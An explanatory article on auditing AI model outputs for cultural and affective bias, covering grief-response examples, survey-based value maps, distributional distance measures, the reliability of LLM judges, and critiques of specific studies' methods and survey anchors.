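# Auditing AI Model Outputs for Cultural and Affective Bias Across Communities

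## What these audits measure, and why correct and consistent answers are not enough

People all over the world ask large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, many questions that have no single right answer, such as whether to move abroad when elderly parents need care, how firmly to contradict a manager, or what to write to a friend in mourning. An audit for cultural and affective bias is a planned examination of a model's outputs against stated criteria to find out whom the outputs serve badly, and how. It covers customs and values (the cultural side) and the feelings that a model expresses, expects or encourages (the affective side).

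These audits differ from two more familiar tests. A consistency check tests whether a model gives the same answer when a question is reworded or translated. A ground-truth check scores answers against a single answer that the testers chose in advance as correct. An answer can pass both checks and still suit one community much better than another.

### One reply, two bereaved users

Suppose a woman in Ohio and a woman in Hamburg have each lost their father this week. They write to a chatbot, one in English and the other in German, that they cannot stop crying. Both get the same reply in their own language: crying is a normal part of grief, grief follows no fixed timetable, the pain eases for most people, and memories of her father will become a comfort. The reply ends by suggesting an evening of photographs and favourite stories.

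If the two women are typical of their countries, this suits the woman in Ohio better than the woman in Hamburg. Koopmann-Holm and Tsai (2014), in *Focusing on the negative*, compared sympathy cards from the two countries and found less negative and more positive content in the American ones. German cards were also more likely to show images of death, according to *Cultural Scripts of Traumatic Stress*, an article on how cultures understand trauma. According to *Stanford research* (2015), a Stanford University news report on the work, the psychologists asked participants which card they would send to an acquaintance whose father had died. One was black and white, with phrases such as "In deep sadness", and the other was colourful, with phrases such as "Memories will bring comfort".

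The psychologists think this is because Americans want to avoid negative feelings more than Germans do. They tested this explanation by having some participants push negative images away and others pull them closer. In both countries, those who pushed the images away were less likely to pick the gloomy card. This supports the explanation better than the card choices alone, since Americans and Germans differ in many other ways.

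The card a sender prefers may not be the one that most comforts the recipient. In *What constitutes a compassionate response?*, Koopmann-Holm, Bruchmann and colleagues asked 152 Americans and 315 Germans how comforting they would find various cards if they received them. Americans found the negative cards less comforting than Germans did, and the positive cards more comforting. The participants rated cards, not chatbot replies, and many Germans will want cheering up. Still, we can predict from the average difference that the woman in Hamburg is more likely to feel hurried past her father's death.

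The reply passes both standard tests. It passes the consistency check because the chatbot gives the same advice when asked twenty times, in several wordings and both languages. It passes the ground-truth check because every statement in it about grief is accurate. Neither test contains any information about the two readers, so neither could have caught the problem. A chatbot that dwelt on the loss with the woman in Hamburg and on the memories with the woman in Ohio would do worse on a consistency check across languages than the one that sent both the same text.

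Baluta (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models*, found something similar in a real model. Baluta gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 twelve prompts in six European languages, three times each. One prompt asked for meaningful ways to honour an elderly relative who had died. None of the Romanian replies mentioned the Orthodox customs a Romanian would expect, such as *parastas* (a memorial service) or *coliva* (a dish of sweetened boiled wheat). Baluta judged the advice "technically correct but culturally generic". This is one assessor's judgement of one model, though the assessor has twelve years' experience of language testing.

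In a reverse case from the same study, only the German replies to a prompt about emotional support included the phone number of a national crisis line. A consistency check across languages would flag the mismatch but would not show whether the German replies included too much or the replies in the other five languages too little.

A sadder reply would not suit everyone either. Hernandez, Llerena and colleagues (2025), in *Compassion in Mexico and the United States*, found that Mexicans picture a compassionate face with more sadness and less happiness than Americans do. They cite earlier work in which Ecuadorians pictured one with about equal positive and negative emotion. The informants in *The New ICD-11 Prolonged Grief Disorder Guidelines in Japan* often described bereaved people who hide their emotion in public and do not want to bother those around them. For such a person, the jarring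 part of a reply might be the advice to gather the family and tell stories.

### Affect, valence and arousal

Affect is the emotional side of a text or response, including its tone. *Whose Emotions and Moral Sentiments Do Language Models Reflect?* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2024) also counts moral sentiment, such as concern for care, fairness or loyalty. The paper illustrates the difference between affect and opinion with two statements in favour of face masks, one about love and respect for the community and the other about heartbreak at lives lost. An audit that recorded only the writer's position would score the two as identical.

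Psychologists often place emotions on two scales. Valence is how pleasant an emotion is, and arousal is how activated or calm it is. James Russell's 1980 circumplex model sets the two scales at right angles, dividing emotions into four quadrants. In *Tears or Cheers?*, Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026) sorted fourteen emotions this way for CEDAR, a test of whether models can tell what a scene makes people in different language communities feel.

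| | High arousal | Low arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | Quadrant I: amusement, happiness, surprise | Quadrant IV: awe, contentment, desire, relief, sympathy |
| Unpleasant | Quadrant II: anger, disgust, fear, pain | Quadrant III: embarrassment, sadness |

On this map, the two sympathy cards differ mainly in valence. "In deep sadness" belongs in quadrant III, while a comforting memory is closer to quadrant IV. Any score by quadrant depends on how the researchers sorted the emotions, and some of their choices are debatable. Surprise can be unpleasant, for example, and sympathy is placed in the pleasant half, which fits the American card better than the German one.

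### What stands for a culture

Nobody can sample a culture directly, so every study picks a cultural proxy, an observable trait that stands for the culture. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, uses country. Dai and colleagues use language. Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026), in *Not What, But How*, use online forums, with 57 Reddit communities standing for seven countries.

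All of these proxies are rough. CEDAR has one set of labels for Spanish, yet Hernandez and colleagues review a comparison in which Ecuadorians reported more fear and sadness over a month than Spaniards did. People who post on a forum about India are not a representative sample of India's population. A country average hides differences between regions, religions and generations.

The reference population is the group of people whose answers, emotions or judgements an auditor compares with the model's output. For CEDAR, the researchers recruited native speakers through Prolific, a website for paid study participants, and had at least five people judge each scene. One scene shows white lanterns, which tend to suggest mourning in East Asia, while people elsewhere may see the scene as tranquil or even festive. Dai and colleagues call the majority label in each language the "ground truth", but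 that label changes from one language to the next, so it describes what a reference population felt.

### Bias as departure from a reference

In these audits, bias means a systematic departure from a stated reference, not unfairness as in everyday speech. He et al. define it as "a systematic statistical tendency" and explicitly set aside unfairness and prejudice. A model that is too cheerful with most German mourners is biased relative to what German mourners find comforting, whereas a single oddly cheerful condolence is an accident. The choice of reference matters because researchers use five different ones, and the same output can match one and miss another.

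The most familiar baseline is a survey population. Jeripity Venkata compares a chatbot's advice with the World Values Survey, a long-running poll of beliefs in many countries. Value maps use similar data to place a model among countries according to its survey answers. Zero bias here means that the advice matches what a country's respondents believe. But matching average opinion does not necessarily make advice good. A woman who asks whether to keep her job after marriage may be asking because she disagrees with the majority around her.

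Other researchers use no human data and take an equal share for each culture as the reference. *DiSCo* (Arora, Saraogi and colleagues, 2026) gives models forced-choice questions, in which the model must pick one of the listed options. One question is what people usually have for breakfast, and the options are eggs, porridge, soy milk and toast, which have hidden tags for the United States, West Java, China and the United Kingdom, respectively. With twelve cultures in the test, an unbiased model would pick each culture's option one time in twelve, after a correction for how often each culture appears. This equal share is a norm rather than an observation of what people do, and it gives West Java the same weight as China, which has many times as many people. The result also depends on the hidden tags, which assign porridge only to West Java even though many British people eat it too.

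Audits can also use human-written text as a baseline. He et al. had models write tweets about COVID-19 and abortion and compared the emotions in them with those in tweets by American liberals and conservatives. A model has zero bias on this measure if its tweets show the same mix of emotions as the human ones. Few people would want a chatbot to express as much anger as people do on Twitter, and the researchers say that whether a close match is desirable depends on the use.

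In a fourth approach, the auditor changes only the identity in a prompt and checks whether the model's response changes. Zero bias means that the response stays the same. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), models assessed the same patient case while only the patient's race or sex varied, either stated outright or implied by a name. The comparison is reliable only if the prompts differ in nothing else. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) criticises a set of paired texts in African American English and "Standard" American English that earlier audits used. The instructions for writing the pairs also changed vocabulary and formality, so a difference in a model's response may have little to do with dialect.

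Identical treatment is the goal in the pain study but the fault in the story of the two mourners. Both positions are reasonable, since a patient's pain does not depend on her name, while comfort does depend on who receives it. An auditor therefore has to decide beforehand whether identity should affect the answer, because measurement cannot settle that question.

Lastly, auditors can use community judgement, which means asking the people concerned. The card study by Koopmann-Holm and colleagues is a good template. Auditors could replace the cards with chatbot replies and have Americans and Germans rate how comforting they are. Of the five references, community judgement comes closest to showing whom a reply serves badly. It is also slow and expensive to collect, and members of a community disagree with one another.

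### From a choice of communities to a score

Auditors follow the same steps whatever reference they use: they choose communities, specify criteria, elicit outputs, score them, and compare groups. Jeripity Venkata's audit shows all five steps clearly.

The communities are ten countries on five continents, each with World Values Survey data. The advice is scored from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). It concerns ten personal dilemmas, each matched to a survey question used for comparison. For example, a dilemma about arranged marriage is matched to opinions on divorce. On the scale built from these questions, Japan scores 4.07 and the United States 3.52, because Japanese respondents accept divorce readily and report little religiosity. Someone who understands individualism differently might well rank the United States higher.

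Jeripity Venkata put the dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in English or the local language, with or without a sentence naming the user's country. This produced 840 replies. Each reply received a score from 1 to 5, and its bias is that score minus the country's rescaled survey score. India's survey answers on women's careers come to 2.08 after rescaling, so a reply that scores 3.9 has a bias of +1.82, towards individualism. The subtraction assumes that a point on the advice scale equals a point on the survey scale. It also assumes measurement invariance, which means that the survey question measures the same thing in the same way in every country.

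The sentence naming the country, such as "I am from India", is a persona prompt, which tells the model either who the user is or whom to speak as. Jeripity Venkata's prompt describes the person who wants advice. He et al. asked models to write a tweet from a liberal or conservative viewpoint, which is closer to acting. A model could be good at impersonating a conservative and poor at advising one. Researchers omit the persona prompt to find the model's default culture, the one its answers reflect when the prompt names none. They include it to measure steerability, or how far the output moves towards the named group.

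Scoring hundreds of thousands of replies by hand is hardly practical, so many auditors use an LLM judge, a language model that labels or scores another model's output. Pawar and colleagues built a separate judge for each feature they studied, such as whether a reply speaks as a member of the community or as an outsider. The judge receives the question, the reply and a rubric (written instructions for scoring), but not the name of the model that wrote the reply. It labels how the reply addresses the user, regardless of whether its facts are correct.

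The judges' labels are more reliable for some features than for others. Two people checked 150 of the judges' decisions for each task. Both agreed with the judge every time on whether a reply claimed a personal history. They agreed with it less often on whether a reply stuck to the topic of the post, one 51 percent of the time and the other 73 percent. One of the judges, Llama-3.1-8B, was also one of the three models under audit, which is not ideal even if it did not know which model wrote each reply.

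Jeripity Venkata used two judges and averaged their scores. The scores correlated at 0.575, so one judge's scores account for about a third of the variation in the other's. This is well above chance, but too low to treat the judges as interchangeable. Even close agreement would not show that the scores are correct, because two judges trained on similar text may share a default culture and therefore make the same mistakes.

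### How far apart two sets of answers lie

Auditors can compare groups by subtraction when one number, such as an average, summarizes each group's answers. But very different sets of answers can have the same average. If half of a model's replies urge complete obedience to parents and half urge complete independence, their average is the same as that of replies that all take a middle position. Emotions may have no sensible average. In these cases, auditors use a distributional distance, a number that measures how far apart two whole sets of answers are.

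The most common starting point is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares the emotions in the model's replies with those in the community's. If one of the two sets is chosen with equal probability and a reply is drawn from it at random, the divergence is the average amount of information, in bits, that the reply's emotion gives about which set it came from. It is 0 if the sets have the same mix of emotions and 1 if they have no emotion in common.

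Take invented shares for three emotions, together with the midpoint between the two sets:

| Emotion | Model | Community | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| Relief | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Happiness | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 |

For each set, multiply every share by the base-2 logarithm of its ratio to the midpoint, and add up the results:

Model: 0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.45) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.3) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.25) = 0.249 + 0 − 0.132 = 0.117

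Community: 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.45) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.3) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.25) = −0.175 + 0 + 0.271 = 0.096

The average of the two is the divergence, about 0.11 bits. Its square root, about 0.33, is the Jensen-Shannon distance. The square root is more practical because it behaves like distance on a map, where the direct route between two places is never longer than a detour through a third.

Neither quantity accounts for which emotions resemble each other. Swapping happiness for anger in the table leaves the result at 0.11 bits. He et al. addressed this by adjusting the shares before comparing them, so that joy counts as closer to love than to anger.

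The Wasserstein distance takes into account how close the categories are to each other. Each set of shares can be pictured as a pile of earth spread over marked positions. The distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth times how far it moves. If sadness, relief and happiness are one step apart on a scale of pleasantness, matching the piles means moving 0.3 of the model's earth two steps, from sadness to happiness, so the distance is 0.6. If happiness were right next to sadness, the distance would be 0.3, while the Jensen-Shannon figures would stay the same. The drawback is that somebody has to choose the positions. Jeripity Venkata mentions DOVE, a framework from Microsoft Research Asia that compares model output with human-written text using optimal transport, the branch of mathematics to which this distance belongs.

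Researchers use the abbreviation "JSD" for both the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the Jensen-Shannon distance, so results labelled "JSD" are easy to misread. He et al. mean the distance, and report one minus it as "alignment". Their method would give the worked case an alignment of 0.67, whereas using the divergence would give 0.89. Arora et al. mean the divergence. Their largest value when testing whether added cultural facts shift a model's choices is 0.018 bits, which looks negligible but is about 0.13 as a distance. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) also uses "JSD" for the divergence.

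The `jensenshannon` function in SciPy, a standard library for scientific computing, returns the distance, and users can set the base of the logarithm. With natural logarithms, the worked case has a divergence of 0.07 and a distance of 0.27, instead of 0.11 and 0.33. A paper could therefore report any of four numbers as the "JSD" for the same pair of heaps.

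## Value surveys given to models

The easiest way to compare a model with a community is to give it a questionnaire that people in many countries have already answered. The auditor doesn't need to recruit new participants, and doesn't need a judge because every answer is a number or a listed option. Most of these audits borrow questions from the World Values Survey, and many report the result as a position on a map.

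### From ten questions to a point on a map

The Inglehart-Welzel cultural map, devised by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, places countries on two axes. According to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), the axis from traditional to secular-rational values measures how large a role religious doctrine plays in a society. The axis from survival to self-expression values indicates how free people are from obligations to kin when they plan their lives. Ten survey questions determine a country's position on the two axes. *Inglehart's values* lists the five used for the traditional-secular axis, and the other five mainly determine the country's position on the survival-self-expression axis.

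| Question | Possible answers | Main axis |
|---|---|---|
| How happy are you? | 1 to 4 | Survival to self-expression |
| Can most people be trusted? | Yes, or one must be careful | Survival to self-expression |
| Have you signed a petition? | Have, might, never would | Survival to self-expression |
| Is homosexuality justifiable? | 1 to 10 | Survival to self-expression |
| Which national goals matter most? | Two out of four | Survival to self-expression |
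| How important is God in your life? | 1 to 10 | Traditional to secular |
| Is abortion justifiable? | 1 to 10 | Traditional to secular |
| How proud are you of your nationality? | 1 to 4 | Traditional to secular |
| Would more respect for authority be good? | Good, don't mind, bad | Traditional to secular |
| Which qualities should children learn? | Up to five out of eleven | Traditional to secular |

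Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) were the first to put a series of GPT models on this map, in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*. They rebuilt the map from 393,536 interviews in the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, and later extended the study to GPT-4o, released in May 2024.

They first standardised each answer by subtracting the average answer and dividing by the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average). If the average rating for the importance of God were 7 and the standard deviation 3, an answer of 4 would become −1. Without this step, questions with ten-point scales would outweigh those with two options.

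Next comes principal component analysis, a method for summarising many measurements in a few. It finds the weighted sum of the ten standardised answers that differs most from one respondent to another, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of what remains. The researchers rotated the two axes so that each question counts mostly towards one of them, and rescaled the scores with the survey's official constants:

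x = 1.81 × (first component) + 0.38

y = 1.61 × (second component) − 0.01

On the map, x runs from survival to self-expression values and y from traditional to secular values. A country's position is the average of its respondents' positions. The two components capture 39 percent of the variation in answers to the ten questions, so the map leaves out most of the differences in how people answered.

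To place a model on the map, the researchers asked it the same ten questions and treated its answers like those of one more respondent. A model may give the same extreme answer every time and end up in a position no country could reach, because a country's position averages the answers of thousands of people who disagree with each other.

### The lean towards Western countries

The prompt told each model that it was "an average human being" answering a survey. Tao and colleagues also tried nine variations, such as "a typical person" and "a world citizen", and averaged each model's positions on the map. They could try only one wording on GPT-3 before OpenAI withdrew it. They then measured the straight-line distance from each model to each of 107 countries and territories.

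GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. GPT-3.5-turbo was closest to Sweden, at 0.24 units, and was 5.14 from Jordan. All five models leaned towards self-expression, but they differed on the secular-traditional axis. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o were more secular, GPT-4-turbo was more traditional, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 were near the global average.

Unusually for this field, the prompt has something close to a right answer, because an average human being should land somewhere near the middle of the map. Finland is far from the middle, so these models incorrectly presented a Nordic respondent's answers as typical, whether or not they also expressed a preference for Nordic values.

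Tao and colleagues then measured steerability by adding a country to the prompt ("born in Thailand and living in Thailand"). For GPT-4o, this cut the average distance to the named country from 2.42 to 1.57, and the distance to Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36. But for 29 percent of countries, the distance did not shrink or even grew. It rose from 0.20 to 2.43 for Finland and from 2.40 to 3.94 for Taiwan.

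*Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the survey test on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their default answers were also systematically skewed. For many countries, naming the country in the prompt again brought the models' answers closer to those of people there. Software that automatically searches for better prompts narrowed the gap further in several tests on held-out data.

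### How much of a position is noise

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested whether a single position per model is as precise as it looks. They put the same ten questions to twelve models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. The best known were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the other nine were small open-weight models with at most 8 billion parameters. The panel therefore provides little evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. The map was based on the 88 countries with complete data.

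Each model answered under 30 prompts, which combined ten descriptions of the respondent with three tones. The standard tone copied that of Tao and colleagues. The friendly one invited the model to share its "honest thoughts", and the combative one told it to answer "directly and decisively". In a separate test, the researchers used one prompt and asked each question ten times with different random seeds, the numbers that control the randomness in a model's choice of words.

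The models again leaned Western, at least on one axis. All ten that Nguyen and Ahmad could place were in the self-expressive half of the map, including the Chinese ones. On the secular axis, scores ranged widely, from −1.72 for GPT-4o-mini to 3.96 for Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Two Qwen models scored so far towards the secular end that the researchers drew them off the edge of the map. The average of the ten models is close to the position that the researchers take from Tao and colleagues, but the models are so scattered that this is weak evidence of agreement. Being in the self-expressive half of the map is also a much less specific result than being near Finland.

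To separate a model's position from the noise around it, Nguyen and Ahmad calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for every model m and question q:

NSR(m, q) = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

σ_seed is the standard deviation of a model's answers across the ten seeds, and σ_prompt is the standard deviation across the 30 prompts. σ_culture, the "signal", is the standard deviation of the twelve models' average answers to that question. A ratio above 1 means the noise in one model's answers is larger than the typical difference between models. The ratio was above 1 in 49 (42 percent) of the 117 model-question pairs with enough answers to calculate it.

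That count depends on how one combines the two kinds of noise. Suppose the seed noise is 0.3, the prompt noise 0.9 and the signal 1.0. Adding the noise gives (0.3 + 0.9) / 1.0 = 1.2, so the pair fails. But independent sources of noise partly cancel out, so the usual method is to take the root-sum-of-squares, which gives √(0.3² + 0.9²) / 1.0 = √0.90 ≈ 0.95, and the pair passes.

Nguyen and Ahmad deliberately chose addition as an upper bound. An upper bound is cautious for deciding that a pair is reliable, since a pair that passes would pass under either formula, but not for deciding that a pair is unreliable, and the headline figure counts unreliable pairs. With the root-sum-of-squares, based on the noise figures they publish for each pair, about 37 of the 117 pairs are still above 1, which is almost a third. Several others are so close to 1 that rounding could put them above it.

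The "signal" here, σ_culture, measures how much models differ from one another, not how much countries do. If all twelve models gave nearly the same Scandinavian answer to a question, the spread between them would be tiny and their ratios could be enormous, yet the audit would have shown quite clearly that none of them answers like a Jordanian. The ratio tests whether an auditor can tell one model from another, so it does not test the Western lean, which is a claim about how models compare with countries.

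Model size did not predict reliability. GPT-4o exceeded the threshold on six of ten questions, the smaller GPT-4o-mini on two, and Qwen2.5-3B on none. Yi-6B, another small Chinese model, exceeded it on nine. Claude Sonnet 4.6 exceeded it on one, but the researchers could not vary its seed and counted its seed noise as zero, so its true ratios are probably higher.

A model can have a low ratio even when its answers are unstable. Claude's answer on whether homosexuality is justifiable differed from its answer to the first prompt on 25 of the other 29 prompts. Its ratio on that question was still only 0.57, because answers across the group of models varied so widely that Claude's own variation was small by comparison.

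Tone alone changed where models fell on the map. The largest shift was 2.41 units, for Mistral-7B from the French company Mistral, and the smallest was 0.11, for Qwen2.5-3B. On average, both the friendly and the combative tone moved models towards self-expression and secular values. Nguyen and Ahmad compare the largest shift to the distance between countries. It is not comparable with the distances that Tao and colleagues report, because Nguyen and Ahmad standardised with country averages. These vary less than individuals do, so one extreme answer moves a model further on their map.

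They recommend publishing the ratio for each question and drawing no cultural conclusions from questions where it exceeds 1. This would remove four of the ten questions for the median model. The advice is sound for single questions, but it undermines the map, which needs all ten.

### Where the lean comes from

Tao and colleagues suggest that the models' lean toward self-expression may come from the training text, the English prompts or the values of American developers. Nguyen and Ahmad doubt the first explanation, because models trained heavily on Chinese text leaned the same way. They also tested AceGPT-7B, a model trained further on Arabic text, but it left too many survey questions unanswered to be placed on the map. Their evidence against the training-data explanation is weak, because the models were small and the researchers questioned all of them in English.

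Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They replaced survey questions with 281 statements from Kialo, a debating website, and asked models whether they agreed. They scored the answers on Geert Hofstede's six cultural dimensions, which include individualism and acceptance of unequal power. On all six dimensions, two American models (GPT-4.1 and Llama 3) differed from two Chinese models (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5) in the same direction as Americans differ from Chinese people. For example, the American models tended to support a ban on unpaid internships, while the Chinese models tended to oppose it.

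However, this comparison used only the statements on which the two groups of models disagreed. That exaggerates the gap between them, but does not by itself determine which group falls on which side. The Chinese models may well give more Chinese answers than the American models do and still be closer to Sweden than to China on the map's ten questions.

### Refusals as data

Llama 3.1-8B gave no usable answer on homosexuality or abortion under any of the 30 prompts, and AceGPT-7B gave none on national pride. Scoring missing answers as zero variation would make a model look perfectly reliable, so Nguyen and Ahmad excluded those model-question pairs, which left both models without a position on the map.

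Human surveys record missing answers better than surveys of models do. The World Values Survey questionnaire has separate codes for "don't know" and for no answer or a refusal, and it instructs interviewers not to read those options aloud. IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024), an entry in an international catalogue of household surveys, reports that of 2,596 people in the American data on confidence in the government, 16 gave no answer and one did not know. An audit could report both counts for each question and model.

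Records of refusals would be informative because models do not refuse at random. When Tao and colleagues told GPT-3.5-turbo to answer as a person from Libya, it declined one of the questions in every wording, so that part of the results excludes Libya. An audit that omits such cases without reporting them may miss the countries and topics that a model handles worst. A refusal may also be good behaviour, and a chatbot that declines to rate abortion from 1 to 10 might still be helpful to a woman who is considering one.

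Nguyen and Ahmad counted an answer as a refusal whenever their software could not read it as a number or an option. AceGPT-7B gave a readable answer to the question about happiness under only 6 of the 30 prompts. Safety training is unlikely to forbid a model to say how happy people are, so some of these failures were probably formatting problems. The refusals on sensitive topics were not absolute either. With more randomness in its output, Llama 3.1-8B rated homosexuality in three out of ten attempts.

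Rewording a question to get around a refusal can make the answers less reliable. In an earlier run, the researchers asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT-7B had refused the original wording. The median ratio for that question was 1.45, the worst of the ten. With the survey's own wording, it fell to 0.95, and abortion became the least reliable question.

### Three assumptions behind a survey score

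Anyone who concludes from a questionnaire that a model has Nordic values assumes that its answers would stay the same if the question format changed, that they predict its answers to other questions, and, if the model is to serve other countries, that a prompt can change them. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) calls these assumptions stability, extrapolability and steerability, and tests them on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, which were leading models at the time.

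One test of stability used 180 questions from international opinion surveys and varied only the order of the options and whether the model had to answer with a number or with the text of an option. The answers often shifted by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the data. This is a more useful yardstick than the spread between models because it shows directly that a question's layout can matter more than the difference between two countries.

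The researchers also tested values that models reveal indirectly. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and the models chose between them. Asking the models for reasons before the rating changed their preferences considerably on several dimensions, most of all between long-term and short-term orientation. So did telling the model that it was a career coach instead of a hiring manager. This change of role is somewhat less trivial than the researchers suggest, since a coach and a manager want different things from a letter.

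Khan and colleagues tested extrapolability by having models answer Hofstede's questionnaire on behalf of 65 countries. They grouped the countries by their scores on all six dimensions, then checked whether fewer dimensions would produce the same groups. With only one or two dimensions, the match was close to chance. The same was true of the human data, so this is a weakness of short questionnaires in general. It still gives reason to doubt that ten questions can predict a model's advice on marriage or illness.

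Khan and colleagues' result on steerability seems to contradict that of Tao and colleagues, but both can hold because they made different comparisons. When Khan and colleagues had models answer on behalf of a named country, the answers were on average 6.14 times as far from human answers as different countries' answers were from each other. Automatically optimised prompts reduced this to 1.94 times. So asking Indonesians would be a better way to guess what Nigerians think than asking a model to answer as a Nigerian. Tao and colleagues compared a model's answers before and after the prompt, on ten questions, while Khan and colleagues compared models' answers with those of real people in other countries, on 180.

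Part of the gap, however, comes from the arithmetic. A country's average on a four-point question can be 2.5, but a model that picks one option will miss that by at least half a point. This is 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than the standard deviation between countries. Even a model that always chose the most popular answer in Nigeria would score as a poor match for Nigeria. Comparing whole sets of answers avoids the problem. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale do this in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, using World Values Survey data. They work in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese, which also addresses the reliance on English prompts.

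### Answers that nobody forces

Khan and colleagues re-examined an earlier finding that GPT-4o values human lives differently by nationality, ranking American lives below Chinese lives and Chinese lives below Pakistani lives. The earlier study had made the model choose between two groups of people. Khan and colleagues also found unequal values when they used a four-point scale without a neutral option. When they added "no preference" as a fifth option, GPT-4o picked it every time, for every pair among eleven countries.

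The forced version may have revealed a real leaning that training had masked with polite answers, but it could equally have created a preference by ruling out the honest reply. The experiment does not show which explanation is right. It does show that the claim "GPT-4o ranks lives by nationality" applies to GPT-4o when it has no neutral option, and few users ask their questions that way. Forced choices between equally valid customs, such as what to eat for breakfast, raise the same difficulty.

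Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025), in *Break the Checkbox*, tested such constraints more broadly, using the World Values Survey and Hofstede's dimensions. Models matched the target cultures better when they did not have to pick an option, and reordering the options produced inconsistent answers. A forced format may therefore make a model look less culturally competent than it is.

*LLM-GLOBE* (2024) compared American and Chinese models. On closed questions, the Chinese models scored higher on every cultural dimension. This more likely reflects a tendency to choose high numbers, which people also show, than real cultural differences on every dimension. The researchers judged the models' free answers to be far more accurate.

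Free-text answers have to be scored, which brings back the problems with LLM judges. Kabir and colleagues recommend more flexible evaluations built around specific cultural proxies, though they do not conclude that surveys are useless. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) goes further and rejects comparison with survey statistics as a test of cultural alignment, whatever the scores.

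### Everyday dilemmas with survey anchors

Jeripity Venkata compromises by asking models for advice on personal dilemmas, as users do, and using the survey only as the reference. This solves some of the problems above, because the model does not have to pretend to be a person with a nationality or choose a number. The models refused none of the requests, although several of the dilemmas are as sensitive as anything on the map.

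Overall, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave advice 0.76 points more individualist, on a five-point scale, than the survey answers from the countries concerned. The gap was 1.85 for Nigeria and 0.82 for India. Japan was the only country for which the advice was more collectivist than the survey answers, by 0.43 points. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to outdated stereotypes of Japan in the training data.

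These figures are only as good as the survey anchors, and the anchors have serious faults. The paper identifies them by their question numbers in the latest wave of the World Values Survey. Four of the five numbers belong to other questions in the survey's own questionnaire:

| Number | Label in the dilemma study | Question in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Q6 | Religion | Importance of religion |
| Q31 | Obedience | Whether men make better business executives |
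| Q45 | Divorce | Whether more respect for authority would be good |
| Q71 | Authority | Confidence in the government |
| Q75 | Gender roles | Confidence in universities |

The catalogue entries for the data files agree with the questionnaire on Q45, Q71 and Q75. If Jeripity Venkata used the question numbers given in the paper, eight of the ten dilemmas were compared with the wrong survey question. The advice on whether to give up a career after marriage, which showed one of the largest gaps, would then have been measured against people's confidence in universities.

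The same mix-up may partly explain Japan's exceptional position. Japan has the highest possible score, 5.00, on the question labelled "divorce". For an earlier wave, IHSN's *World Values Survey 2010, Wave 6* (2021) gives a Japanese average of 2.73 out of 3 on respect for authority, where 3 means that more of it would be bad. So the 5.00 could reflect dislike of authority rather than views on divorce. The mix-up cannot be the whole explanation, because the reversal remained when Jeripity Venkata left out the marriage dilemmas. Japan also scores 5.00 on religion, the one anchor with the right label, which also makes the advice look collectivist by comparison.

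The rescaling also seems to have stretched the scores between the lowest and the highest country. According to the paper, a score of 1.00 or 5.00 means that a country's average lies at the very end of the answer scale, but this would require every respondent in China to express the greatest possible confidence in the government and every respondent in Mexico to express none. The American answers also suggest stretching, since the paper's stated formula gives about 3.6 for the catalogue's Q71 counts, while the paper reports 4.10. A stretched score shows only where a country stands relative to others, so subtracting it from a reply's score does not produce a meaningful number of points.

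Even the paper's worked example uses the wrong score for India. It gives 2.08 as the score on women's careers, but that is India's average over all five questions. The table lists 1.00 for women's careers, so the bias in the example would be +2.90, not +1.82.

Some of the findings do not depend on the anchors. When the user named a country, Claude's advice was slightly more collectivist in the local language than in English, by 0.14 points. Gemini's was slightly more individualist by the same amount, and GPT-5.4's showed no clear difference. These comparisons hold the country and the dilemma constant. Comparisons between countries are less reliable because the judges' instructions named the user's country, and a judge that associates India with collectivism may rate a reply as more collectivist when the user is Indian.

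Jeripity Venkata also ran each prompt only once and in one wording, so the paper does not measure how much a reply would change under the friendly and combative prompts that moved Mistral-7B across the map. Using dilemmas fixes the artificiality of the questionnaire but leaves this noise unmeasured. It also makes the choice of survey question more important, because someone now has to justify using an opinion about authority or religion as the standard for advice about a job.

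### What a survey audit can say about replies to users

Social scientists trust values surveys partly because people's answers have some connection with what they do. Tao and colleagues warn against assuming the same of models, and they did not test whether a model's position on the map predicts its everyday replies. The assumption looks especially doubtful for several of the ten questions. A model has no nationality to be proud of and has never signed a petition, so its answer is a guess about the person the prompt describes.

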